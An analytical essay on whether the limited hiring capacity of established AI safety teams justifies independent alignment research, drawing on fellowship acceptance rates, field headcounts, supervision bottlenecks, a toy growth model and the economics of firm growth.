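# Limited hiring capacity of established AI safety teams as a reason for independent alignment research

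## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, including in situations nobody foresaw and when the systems outperform the people checking them. People do this work in companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes, and some do it alone, supported by a grant or savings. People have long disagreed about whether newcomers should work alone. One argument in favour is that the organisations get far more applications than they have posts, so independent researchers are mostly qualified people for whom there was no room. This argument has no settled name, but it can be called "the overflow argument".

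In a hypothetical case, a software engineer with four years in industry wins a place on a fellowship. Fellowships are paid research placements of a few months under a mentor, and they are the usual way into the field. The project goes well and the mentor writes a warm reference. The engineer then applies to every established team, meaning the safety teams inside AI companies and the nonprofit and government research groups with their own staff, managers and track record. All of them reject the engineer, two after a final interview. So the engineer writes a short proposal asking a grantmaking fund for a year's salary to continue the project at home.

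This engineer is invented, but the circumstances are ordinary. *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* describes a real engineer with three and a half years' experience, some of it at Amazon, who retrained on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which has paid many independent researchers. Partway through the grant, the engineer got a place at MATS, a large fellowship programme for AI safety researchers. The engineer planned to live on the rest of the grant afterwards while looking for a job as a research engineer.

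### Who employs alignment researchers, and what working alone involves

Most employers in technical AI safety are small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations doing this work and estimates that they had about 620 full-time equivalent active staff in September 2025, compared with a 2022 estimate of roughly 300. It counts 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. More than three quarters of the organisations have ten people or fewer. These numbers are rough because they are based on the organisations' websites, and commenters objected that the list misses dozens of groups, as well as academics who do safety research without calling it that. The list also leaves out nearly everyone who works alone.

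Alignment researchers at companies are well paid and have a lot of equipment and many colleagues. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reviewed the companies' job advertisements in October 2026. OpenAI wanted alignment researchers to design experiments that test whether a model follows human intentions. Anthropic offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and its sample project was to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then measure how well existing defences hold up.

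An independent researcher has no employer or manager. John Wentworth, one of the better-known ones, describes this kind of self-employment in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. Wentworth sets the research agenda, spends about a day on each grant application, hears back in about a month, and publishes most of the results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two public discussion sites. Wentworth's income was about $90,000 in the year of writing. Part of such an income can come from grants. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report records $35,000 for Wentworth to test the conjecture that very different learning systems arrive at the same high-level concepts. Wentworth recommends independent research for its freedom. Someone who prefers it to a job isn't doing it because established teams lacked the capacity to hire them, so the overflow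 argument has no bearing on whether they chose well.

### The premises and what would test them

For the engineer with the rejections, the argument runs as follows.

1. More qualified people apply to established teams than those teams hire.
2. The teams cannot take more of them.
3. The people left over have no better use of their time than independent research.

Advice to concentrate talent in established teams therefore offers nothing to people who have already tried to join one without success. Such advice is still common. For example, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) asks readers to apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas and warns that they may hear nothing back.

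The claim about applicants depends on their being qualified, and the number of applications is weak evidence that they are. MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, or one for every eighteen people. That rate is ordinary, since a typical hiring process accepts between 1 and 10% of applicants, according to 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018). Application counts can also make jobs look scarcer than they are, because the same person may apply to several teams. If a thousand people each apply to the same ten teams and each team hires five, every team takes one applicant in two hundred, but one person in twenty finds a job.

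Better evidence would come from employers' records of how many candidates cleared the hiring bar (the level of ability an employer requires before it will fill a post) but got no offer. The later careers of rejected candidates would also help. If many of them do good research elsewhere within a year or two, the teams were probably turning away people they could have used. Places that stay empty despite many applicants count against the premise. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many also take fewer people than they have room for.

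The claim that established teams cannot take more people could mean two things. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and heard about two different obstacles. One was that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, even when there is money to pay them. The other was an internal limit on headcount, which stopped some larger organisations from hiring when they clearly had the capacity, and which they could change quickly. To find out which obstacle applies, it would help to know how many people each supervisor already has, whether approved posts are empty, and what happened to the research at teams that grew fast.

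The premise should also specify when it applies, because hiring capacity changes. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026) mentions a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. A team that has no room in March may have some in October, in which case "keep applying" has some value as advice to the engineer.

The remaining claim is that the people left over have no better option. It is the hardest to check because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. The engineer could go back to an ordinary software job and reapply, start a doctorate, join a university group, move into the management and operations roles that safety organisations struggle to fill, or help to found something new. The ideal study would compare rejected applicants of similar ability, with and without a personal grant, two years later. The existing evidence is much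 weaker. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 about employers, publications and funding, and got 123 responses. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The survey also excludes the people MATS rejected, who matter most for the overflow argument.

### Unavoidable is not the same as valuable

If all three premises hold, these people can stay in full-time alignment research only by working independently. The premises do not establish that the independent work is valuable, though people often draw that conclusion too. Independent research could be someone's best remaining option and still not produce results or skills that justify the grant, the time spent reviewing the application, and a year of the researcher's life.

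Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, describes a surplus of skilled applicants without recommending that they work alone. He wrote that many of the applicants MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers who cannot find anything better, and gave independent research as an example of something worse for them than the fellowship. Kidd sees the applications, but he also has an interest in a larger MATS.

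The two conclusions are in some tension. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in *Some advice on independent research* (2022) that people whose skills are not yet good enough for an existing institution may not get far on their own either. If so, the rejection that leaves someone no choice but to work independently is also a reason to doubt their work.

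How strongly limited hiring capacity supports independent research depends on why teams reject applicants. If thirty people met a team's standard and it had one post, it turned away twenty-nine good researchers, and the rejections are little evidence about their ability. A rejection is strong evidence if the team had ten posts and filled only two. An advocate of the overflow argument who also wants to defend the quality of independent work therefore needs the rejections to result from a shortage of posts, and a grantmaker reading the engineer's proposal would like to know whether they did.

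"Valuable" can also mean several things. Hobbhahn thought independent research was a good option when no organisation works on the topic, and also as a way to build skills for a job or to bridge two jobs. A grant to bridge two jobs may be money well spent even if it produces no research worth reading, as long as a team hires the person afterwards, whereas a grant for an unfashionable research agenda has to produce useful results.

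### Short of managers, short of money, short of talent

The question of why teams turn people away is part of an older debate about what the field lacks most. That debate goes back at least to 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), and its terms have caused confusion ever since, as 80,000 Hours later conceded. The terms below concern absorptive capacity, meaning how many new people or how much new money an organisation or field can take on in a year and still use well.

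An organisation is management-constrained when it has too few people who can supervise research, so that more money or more applicants would add little. In alignment, this work falls to research leads, who can choose a direction and supervise others working on it, but only a few at a time. Grantmakers can face the same constraint. In a discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a team lead at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), said the team could hire only so many people early in their careers before it needed more experienced managers to take them on.

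A team is funding-constrained when suitable people and supervisors exist but it cannot pay them. For example, a village school may have an empty classroom, a head teacher with time to spare and two good applicants, but no money to pay either applicant.

An organisation is talent-constrained when it lacks people good enough to do the work it needs done, however many apply. A hospital with the salary and operating theatre ready for a children's heart surgeon can advertise for a year, receive two hundred applications and find nobody who has done the operation. The EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* contrasts this with a shortage of money, using two imaginary organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million, which just covers its costs, and has had to pass up several suitable candidates.

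A heavily simplified example shows how these shortages affect the overflow argument. Assume the number of researchers a team can add in a year is the smallest of three numbers: the new money divided by the cost of a researcher, the free places under its research leads, and the qualified applicants. Suppose a team has $5 million, enough for twenty researchers at $250,000 each, and three research leads with room for four people each, which makes twelve places. If thirty qualified people apply, the team hires twelve and turns away eighteen. Another $5 million would not change that, but a fourth research lead would add four places. If only eight applicants are qualified, the team hires all eight and there is no qualified surplus, however many unqualified people apply.

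There can be a surplus of qualified people only if money, management or a decision by the employer limits the team's growth. Anyone who says the field is talent-constrained therefore denies the overflow argument's first premise, at least for the kind of researcher the teams are looking for. Both sides can be right about different kinds of researcher. In *Think twice*, 80,000 Hours recommended naming the specific skills in short supply instead of referring to "talent" in general. A shortage of research leads is itself a shortage of people with a rare skill.

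The arithmetic also simplifies how real organisations work. The same article notes that constraints are a matter of degree and that an organisation can be short of both money and a certain kind of hire. An organisation can sometimes recruit managers by offering higher pay, but this can be expensive. If a team of ten equally paid people raises every salary by a tenth to attract an eleventh, hiring that person adds about twice the old salary to the payroll.

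The resource in short supply also changes over time. In 2023 many people in the field thought money was tight. By the autumn of 2026, Coefficient Giving forecast in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding would exceed $1 billion for the year, compared with $351 million in 2025, and said there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Rodriguez likewise attributes the slow growth of safety organisations to a failure to find the right people. An argument about overflow that was sound in one of those years may therefore fail in the other.

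### Hobbhahn's version

Hobbhahn's 2023 statement of the surplus is the best known, but it supports the overflow argument less than people who cite it may think. Hobbhahn held that able people were going to waste because existing organisations did not grow fast enough to employ them, but rejected the idea that working alone was the best use of these people. Hobbhahn considered independent research only a "band-aid", a temporary answer for a small group, and argued that the field needed more organisations.

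This objection to the argument may hold only from a funder's point of view. A funder can pay for a new organisation instead of ten personal grants, but an engineer whom existing teams have rejected cannot take a job at an organisation that does not exist yet. A grant may well be the best option available to that engineer that year.

Hobbhahn acknowledged having a stake in the matter. Apollo Research was new and in the middle of a hiring round, and a founder gains if funders become more willing to support young organisations. Being a founder also gave Hobbhahn a view of the applications that outsiders lacked. Hobbhahn had a low opinion of working alone and had experience of it, having done independent research alongside a doctorate for about a year by late 2022, with plans to try it full-time for six months. Hobbhahn later said that Apollo would almost certainly not have existed without MATS.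 Hobbhahn estimated that there were somewhere between two and twenty suitable people for every place, but said this was based on intuition.

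## How many qualified people are turned away

If Hobbhahn's 2023 estimate of two to twenty suitable people for every place is right, the first premise of the overflow argument holds. The range is wide because Hobbhahn used two standards. The low end counted people who could do useful work within about a month of starting a job, and the high end counted those who could do so within half a year with decent mentoring. Most of the people in the high estimate therefore needed training first, from mentors who were themselves in short supply.

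Hobbhahn based the guess on several impressions. Apollo Research had enough applicants who seemed good to staff a handful of new organisations. Hobbhahn had also seen MATS and two training courses turn down people who seemed able to contribute, and Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and others reject candidates who, in Hobbhahn's view, clearly should have been hired somewhere. Some MATS graduates were struggling to find full-time work, and engineers with machine-learning jobs elsewhere wanted to move into AI safety but could not. Other employers described rejecting candidates because of a shortage of money or mentors. Hobbhahn gave no figures for any of this, partly for confidentiality, and hoped someone would do a proper estimate.

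Reviewers' impressions of how many good candidates are turned away also overlap. Someone who applied unsuccessfully to MATS, a training course, Anthropic and Apollo in the same year contributes to four of them. Four reviewers who read the same hundred CVs could each be convinced that the field is wasting a hundred good candidates, so adding their estimates together would count the same people four times.

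### What the newer figures count

Most of the recent numbers are for fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review, found that many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants and projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete one in 2026. In a January 2026 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd put the acceptance rate of Anthropic's fellowship at about 2%. MATS was accepting 4 or 5% of everyone who filled in its first form, but about 7% of those who finished the whole application. Kidd thought 7% was the better figure to use. The lower rate also counts people who dropped out partway, whom MATS never turned away.

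These low acceptance rates are hard to reconcile with the places that some fellowships leave empty. According to the review, at least a few of fifteen to twenty policy and governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they could have taken, possibly because they had trouble finding applicants who met the basic requirements. If so, those programmes had no surplus of qualified applicants, however many people they rejected. But programmes may also misjudge applicants because, according to the review, staff who receive thousands of applications have little time for each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. A programme can therefore leave a place empty and reject someone who would have filled it well. Both explanations may be true. The figures on acceptance and empty places come from the review author's research, which had not yet been published,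 so readers could not check how many places stayed empty or why.

Anthropic reported in one advertisement for its fellowship that over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer, and in a later one gave a range of 25 to 50%. With Kidd's 2% acceptance rate, this means that out of every thousand applicants, about twenty get in and five to ten receive an offer from Anthropic. The other ten to fifteen passed a very selective screen and spent four months in the programme. They look like the people described in the overflow argument, except that many of Anthropic's former fellows went on to safety work at other organisations. Anthropic does not explain in the advertisements whether the fellows without offers fell short of its standard or whether it had no position for them.

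A ratio of people to jobs also requires a count of the jobs, and the available counts are poor. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* is the latest, and it counts about 1,100 people, including technical staff and people in policy, governance and advocacy. The review's author could not find a reliable figure for 2026. The 2025 count is probably too low. A commenter noticed that the new version had also raised the numbers for past years, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low.

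The error may be larger for the companies. The 2025 count lists 25 people at OpenAI, including governance staff. Mentat, a news-summary site, reports that a Bloomberg columnist counted about 200 safety staff there in early 2026, and about 373 across four companies. The columnist presumably used a broader definition of safety work.

If the field has 1,100 people and grows by a quarter in a year, it adds about 275 posts for the 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing fellowships, or seven to nine people per post. If the field is twice as large, or grows twice as fast, there are 550 new posts and about four people for each. The estimate leaves out posts that open when somebody leaves. It also counts every fellow as a job-seeker, although some are not. A fifth of MATS fellows have no bachelor's degree yet, and many of them will presumably go back to university. Chris Clay, who compiled the records of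 several programmes, found that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. Still, four to nine people per post is a rough indication of how crowded the field is, and it includes only people whom at least one programme selected for training.

### Counting rejections and counting people

Rejection rates are a much worse guide to the surplus. In the earlier example of a thousand people who all apply to the same ten employers, the employers send out 9,950 rejections between them and fill fifty places. How many qualified people miss out depends on how many there were to begin with:

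| Qualified people among the 1,000 | Qualified and hired | Qualified and left over | Qualified people per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 20 |

Each employer's rejection rate is 99.5% in every row. With fifty qualified applicants, there is no surplus. If a hundred were qualified, the employers could place half of them, so a qualified person's prospects would be far better than the rejection rate suggests. The rows for a hundred and a thousand happen to match the two ends of Hobbhahn's range. The table assumes that employers can tell who is qualified. When they choose badly, more qualified people go without a job and some places go to people who can't do the work.

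Applicants do apply to several programmes at once. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records one season's applications to several fellowships. The MATS application alone took 22 hours, including 13 on applications to particular mentors and 3 on a work test, and did not lead to an offer. yeedrag recommends putting effort into the general MATS form because most other fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their polished answers. Applications after the first therefore take less time, so the same person can easily be counted among the rejections of several programmes.

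Qualified people who are rejected by one employer may later be hired by another. Hobbhahn, in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), guessed that most technology companies working on AI safety get more than a hundred applications per post, and pointed out that even a candidate among the best five is more likely to get a rejection than an offer. Suppose such a candidate has a one-in-five chance with each employer. After ten applications, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A candidate who succeeds on the tenth attempt has been rejected nine times, so nine employers can truthfully report turning away the same excellent person.

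In practice, 89% is too optimistic. The calculation treats the ten decisions as independent, but employers look for similar things, and a candidate with no research experience lacks it in all ten applications. When employers agree more closely, more of the offers go to the same few people and more of the other candidates get none.

### Applications are growing faster than posts

The surplus may be growing, even if its size is unknown. Kidd wrote in November 2025 that applications from would-be MATS fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and those from would-be mentors by 2.2, while the number of researchers in post was growing by only 1.25. At those rates, after three years there would be 5.8 times as many applicants for fellowships and just under twice as many researchers. If the number of new posts grows in step with the field, the number of applicants per new post will roughly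 triple over that period.

Kidd gave lower figures later, in the Cognitive Revolution interview, with growth by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year for fellows and about 1.5 for mentors. At the fellows' rate, there would be 2.7 to 4.9 times as many applicants after three years, so the number per new post would rise by 40% to 150% instead of tripling. Kidd credited the 1.25 figure to the 2025 field count, so any error in that count affects it too. The figure is also an average, and Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, was doubling.

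Publicity increases applications too. MATS had only just begun to advertise, sponsoring a major machine-learning conference and the podcast. Applications to BlueDot, which runs introductory courses in AI safety, were growing by about 370% a year, and Kidd thought its marketing was probably the reason. Advertising reaches some excellent people who had never heard of these programmes. But if the number of applicants nearly doubles and the number who could do the work stays the same, the programmes reject more people without turning away more qualified ones.

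The number of places can also grow. MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to Kidd. The rate for summer 2026 was about 5.5%, so the long fall seems to have stopped for now. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes that cohort as its largest so far, with 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and MATS has since gone from two cohorts a year to three. This helps people who want a fellowship, but some months later more trained people also apply for the same jobs.

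### What became of the people who got in

Most former MATS fellows reportedly go on to work in AI safety, which is evidence against a large surplus of qualified people. Kidd said in January 2026 that 80% of the programme's 446 alumni had gone on to permanent jobs in the field, which would be about 357 people. The spring 2026 review gives the same percentage, but for those who took part before 2025.

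The 80% figure makes the job market look somewhat better than it is. Kidd added that some of the 80% are independent researchers living on grants, so the figure counts as successes some of the people who, according to the overflow argument, had nowhere else to go. MATS is also hard to get into, so its alumni had already outcompeted most applicants, and according to the review, a programme with its reputation probably places people better than most others do. Recent fellows may not have entered the job market at all, because about three quarters stay on for an extension of at least six months.

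The evidence for other programmes is more limited. Clay also put the share at about 80% for a group of technical and governance fellowships, but did not formally define working in AI safety and gave several reasons to distrust the number. According to the review, the share for all advanced fellowships is unlikely to be much higher than 80% and is quite possibly lower, especially where the programme is short or remote. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni but does not establish how many were still in the field one, two or three years later. The dataset is also very uneven, with over 200 profiles from MATS and 11 from IAPS, a policy institute.

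The 80% figure cannot be assumed to hold for everyone who finishes a fellowship in 2026. Eighty per cent of 2,000 to 2,500 people is 1,600 to 2,000, which is more than the whole field as counted in 2025 and several times the number of posts it seems to add in a year. Far fewer than 80% may find work, or the field may be much larger, or growing much faster, than the count suggests. Another possibility is that many of those counted as working in AI safety will be on grants, in doctoral programmes or in another fellowship, as some former fellows already are.

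For the years before 2025, though, if most people who completed MATS found work, then any qualified people without work were mostly people who never got into the programme. The alumni figures do not cover them.

### Qualified by whose standard

These estimates all depend on who counts as qualified, and the field has no agreed measure of this. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes interviews with hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications, who wanted people with a strong record who could lead work with little help and cared deeply about AI risk. Hobbhahn's twenty would include an engineer who needs five months of mentoring to become useful, but these managers would probably not count that engineer as qualified. Employers similarly tell Kidd that they have the money and a clear need, but that applicants fall short of the hiring bar,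 which is high partly because newcomers take up managers' time.

The number of people judged qualified in the same MATS cohorts would vary greatly depending on who judged them. A critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued that the typical MATS participant had become weaker over the last few cohorts, and that half the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that this was wrong, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all improved. The critic cared little about additional machine-learning skill and a great deal about whether people understood the problem they were working on. Most MATS mentors, by Kidd's account, care mainly about how well a fellow can carry out research.

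Credentials alone do not show how many qualified people are turned away. Kidd recalled someone remarking that a physics doctorate and three years of running a successful effective altruism group do not make a person qualified for AI safety research, and hoped the field could become broader than that remark implied. But when somebody claimed that Coefficient Giving regularly turns away competent, overqualified applicants, Kidd asked for evidence. The question is fair but difficult to answer from outside, because rejected applicants rarely see the competition.

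A researcher can also be good enough but ineligible. Anthropic's fellows, for example, need permission to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. An excellent researcher without that permission is one more capable person outside established teams, but more posts at those teams would not necessarily help them.

It also matters how steeply ability falls off below the last person hired. Suppose employers take the best fifty people out of a thousand. They lose little by stopping there if the fifty-first is much weaker than the fiftieth, but if the next two hundred are almost as good, rejecting them is a serious waste, even though the rejection rate is the same. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025) models the decision to leave another career for AI safety, and its results depend heavily on the assumed distribution of talent. People deciding whether to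 quit their jobs don't know that distribution or how many others are applying. The problem is worst for mid-career people, who have the most to lose by switching.

The first premise is very likely true by Hobbhahn's looser standard, since a couple of thousand people a year now get through a competitive selection for training, while the field seems to add a few hundred posts. But the published figures do not establish a surplus of qualified people by the hiring managers' stricter standard. Low acceptance rates and unfilled posts are both compatible with a surplus, but neither shows how many of the rejected applicants could have done the job.

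Fellowship programmes could use their own records to count some of the qualified people who are turned away. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares rejection letters from more than twenty organisations and divides rejected applicants into four groups. One group, the near misses, would have been a good fit if the programme had had more room. The other three are people who need more training first, people who are unlikely to be a good fit even with training, and people who applied to the wrong track, such as a technical fellowship when their strengths are in policy.

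Many programmes send the same rejection letter to all four groups. ML4Good, which runs introductory programmes, has seven versions, including one for near misses, and Lateral Workshop writes separately to the best applicants it rejects. Programmes that send different letters could count how many of each they sent. The overflow argument is about the near misses, at least at the fellowship stage. The same person may well be a near miss at three programmes, so the lists would have to be combined to avoid counting people twice. According to the same article, somebody is already building a shared database of applicants, but it is not yet public.

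## How supervision limits the growth of a research team

People in AI safety often explain the lack of places for applicants who were nearly hired by saying that every new researcher needs a supervisor, and the people who can supervise are already busy.

Suppose one of the teams had hired the engineer from the earlier example. The engineer writes good code but can't yet tell which experiments are worth running, so a research lead first has to find a problem that is small enough to finish but still worth solving. After three weeks, the engineer brings a graph that seems to show a new training method halving how often a model deceives its users. The lead asks where the test questions came from, and it turns out that a third of them were also in the training data. Once the engineer removes those, most of the effect disappears. The engineer has lost three weeks, but without the lead's question,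 the team might have spent half a year building on the result.

To ask that question, the lead had to know the project and have time to think about it. A lead with four juniors can probably do this every week. A lead with twelve looks at the graph for five minutes between meetings and praises the work. The twelve may produce more results than the four, but more of them are wrong or unimportant. The juniors also improve more slowly, because they learn largely from someone pointing out their mistakes.

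More leads would solve the problem, but people take years to become leads. They usually learn to choose good research directions by first choosing a few bad ones, and it can take a year to find out that a direction was bad. New leads also learn mostly from existing ones, so a shortage of leads slows the training of more.

Hobbhahn points out in the 2023 post *There should be more AI safety orgs* that organisations in almost all normal industries know that new staff contribute little for the first couple of months and treat the training as an investment. A safety team can do the same, but the training mostly takes up its leads' time, which a bigger grant does not increase.

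### What employers told MATS

The most direct evidence comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman of MATS conducted and analysed them all and wrote the report, with guidance from Kidd. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. The interviewees were typically founders, hiring managers, or leaders of teams or programmes. Most interviews were about technical work, and fewer were about policy and governance.

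MATS concluded that the shortage of senior people led employers to hire only those who needed very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who could set their own agenda and contribute right away. It called this "hyper-selectivity". The hiring managers BlueDot interviewed had similar preferences.

The shortage also affects how employers choose candidates, because a bad hire wastes months of a supervisor's time. Employers relied most on having worked with the candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. They learned more from these than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Some found a three-month fellowship too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

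This finding supports the overflow argument's second premise, that teams cannot take more people, but it weakens the argument that those people should work alone. The people teams reject for this reason need supervision, and independent researchers have no supervisor. The engineer may have been well worth hiring and still make little progress at home. A personal grant is easier to justify for people who can already work independently but cannot prove it, perhaps because no well-known researcher has worked with them. The interviews don't show how many rejected candidates are in that position.

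MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The report does not give the number of interviewees who named supervision as their main difficulty, or estimate how many juniors a senior researcher can mentor before quality drops. The employers were also explaining their own hiring decisions, and may find it easier to cite a lack of supervisors than to admit poor planning. MATS runs fellowships and asks for donations in the report, so it benefits if people believe that fellowships are an essential route to a job. But a finding that employers don't want juniors is awkward for MATS, because it trains them.

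The interviewees' forecasts deserve less weight than their descriptions of current hiring. For an earlier MATS study, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. When a reader asked how well that study had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but its impression was that the predictions had been right in direction.

Other publications agree that supervisors are scarce, but they partly repeat the same evidence. After a conversation with Kidd, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck and adds that other leaders in the field say similar things. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies on the MATS and BlueDot interviews to conclude that senior mentors are in short supply.

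### A model with invented numbers

A small model can illustrate how a shortage of leads limits hiring across a whole field. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose the field has 100 leads and each supervises four juniors. Juniors stay for four years on average, so 100 of the 400 leave their junior posts each year. Fifteen of those become leads and five existing leads quit, so the field gains ten leads, who can supervise 40 more juniors. With the 100 places that juniors vacated, this makes 140 openings.

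If *s* is the number of juniors per lead, *T* the years a junior stays, *p* the share of leavers who become leads and *q* the share of leads who quit each year, the number of leads grows each year by

*ps/T − q*

which here is 0.15 × 4/4 − 0.05, or 10%. At that rate, the number of leads doubles in a little over seven years. The number of applicants does not appear in the formula. Whether 200 or 2,000 qualified people apply, 140 of them get a place.

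| Juniors per lead | Leavers who become leads | Net new leads per year | New places | Vacated places | Openings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 4 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 30% | 25 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 15% | 2.5 | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 6 | 15% | 17.5 | 105 | 150 | 255 |
| 6 | 8% | 7 | 42 | 150 | 192 |

If only 5% of departing juniors become leads, the field stops growing but still hires 100 people a year, so a steady supply of job advertisements doesn't show that the field is growing. If 30% become leads, the field grows by 25% a year, the same rate that Kidd took from the 2025 field count. If that rate is right and the other assumptions are roughly realistic, new leads must be forming about twice as fast as in the first row, supervising more people each, or arriving from outside the field.

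With 100 leads, giving each one six juniors instead of four immediately creates 200 extra places. Later growth depends on how well the juniors learn. If 15% of leavers still become leads, growth rises to 17.5% a year. If the thinner supervision reduces that share to 8%, growth falls to 7%, which is slower than before. If the share is 10%, growth stays the same. Even at 8%, the field with six juniors per lead has more openings than the original one for about eleven years, because it started with more juniors. Someone who expects the most important alignment work to happen sooner than that might accept the worse training, provided that the research is still good enough to be useful, which the model doesn't measure.

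In this model, money can help only indirectly, by increasing the number of leads. If higher salaries attracted ten leads a year from universities or other industries, there would be 80 new places a year instead of 40. This may be realistic, since applications from would-be mentors are growing by half or more each year, according to Kidd's figures. If better pay kept the five leads who would have quit, there would be another 20 places. But if an AI company hires a lead from a nonprofit, it gains four junior places that the nonprofit loses, so the field gains none.

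The model also treats all juniors alike. In practice, a junior in their first month needs much more help than one in their third year, who may be able to help newcomers. A team therefore has some supervision to spare after a year without hiring, but almost none when it has just doubled in size.

### Penrose on the growth of firms

The economist Edith Penrose made a similar point about companies in her 1959 book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, explain her reasoning. First, a firm needs managers who know it from the inside to plan and run any expansion. It can't hire them from outside, because their value lies in their experience of working in that firm with those colleagues. Second, this capacity grows over time as managers learn, recurring problems become routine, and people finish work on one expansion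 and can start on the next. Third, new managers learn the job from existing ones, largely face to face, so the existing managers also limit how quickly the firm can train more. Mahoney (2009), in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, adds that newcomers need the existing managers' time "even to greet" them.

A firm that grows fast in one period will therefore tend to grow more slowly in the next, which economists call the Penrose effect. The slowdown can be deliberate. According to *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, firms with foresight typically slow down before rapid growth damages their current operations. So a safety team that doubled last year and hires almost nobody this year may be managing its growth sensibly.

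Tan and Mahoney describe the earlier tests of the theory as "supportive, but not robust". Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026) have since published a much larger test, *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose’s Theory*, which repeated an earlier study of 11,525 Swedish firms using 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019. They compared each firm's growth through ordinary hiring in one year with its growth in the next. A firm that grew ten percentage points faster than usual in one year grew about 4.4 points more slowly the following year. The slowdown was about five points in firms with fewer than about eleven employees and three points in larger ones. Most AI safety organisations have ten people or fewer, so the figure for small firms is more relevant.

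The Dutch result probably overstates how much scarce managers slow a firm's growth, though the direction of the effect is more believable. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues did not measure managers' time, and a firm that has just filled all its vacancies will hire fewer people the next year even if its managers are idle. Fast-growing firms may also have used up their easiest opportunities. Regressions that compare each firm with its own average also tend to exaggerate this kind of slowdown when they cover only a few years per firm, and the Dutch data had an average of 4.2 yearly observations per firm.

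Research on the Penrose effect also suggests ways around the limit. Tan and Mahoney studied Japanese manufacturers that set up operations in the United States, and found that firms that sent more experienced staff from home were better able to keep growing there. A safety team opening a second office could similarly send several experienced researchers instead of recruiting everyone locally. Tan and Mahoney also cite two studies in which American firms that franchised grew faster than those that opened their own outlets, because franchising demands less of the firm's own managers. Funding a new safety organisation has something in common with franchising, since the founder supplies the management, and a personal grant goes further by leaving the researcher without a manager.

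An organisation can also get around the limit by taking over another whole organisation, including its managers. In the Swedish study, firms that bought others then grew faster through ordinary hiring. The Dutch firms hired more slowly at first, and the benefit appeared two to four years after the purchase. An AI company that absorbs a small safety group and its lead might therefore have to wait before the acquisition lets it take on more juniors.

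### When more researchers do not mean faster research

Penrose's theory concerns how fast an organisation can add people. Fred Brooks addressed a related question, how much they contribute once they arrive, in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, gave the rule that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers have to learn the project from the people who would otherwise be finishing it. More people also have to keep each other informed. If everyone needs to talk to everyone else, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five people and 190 for twenty.

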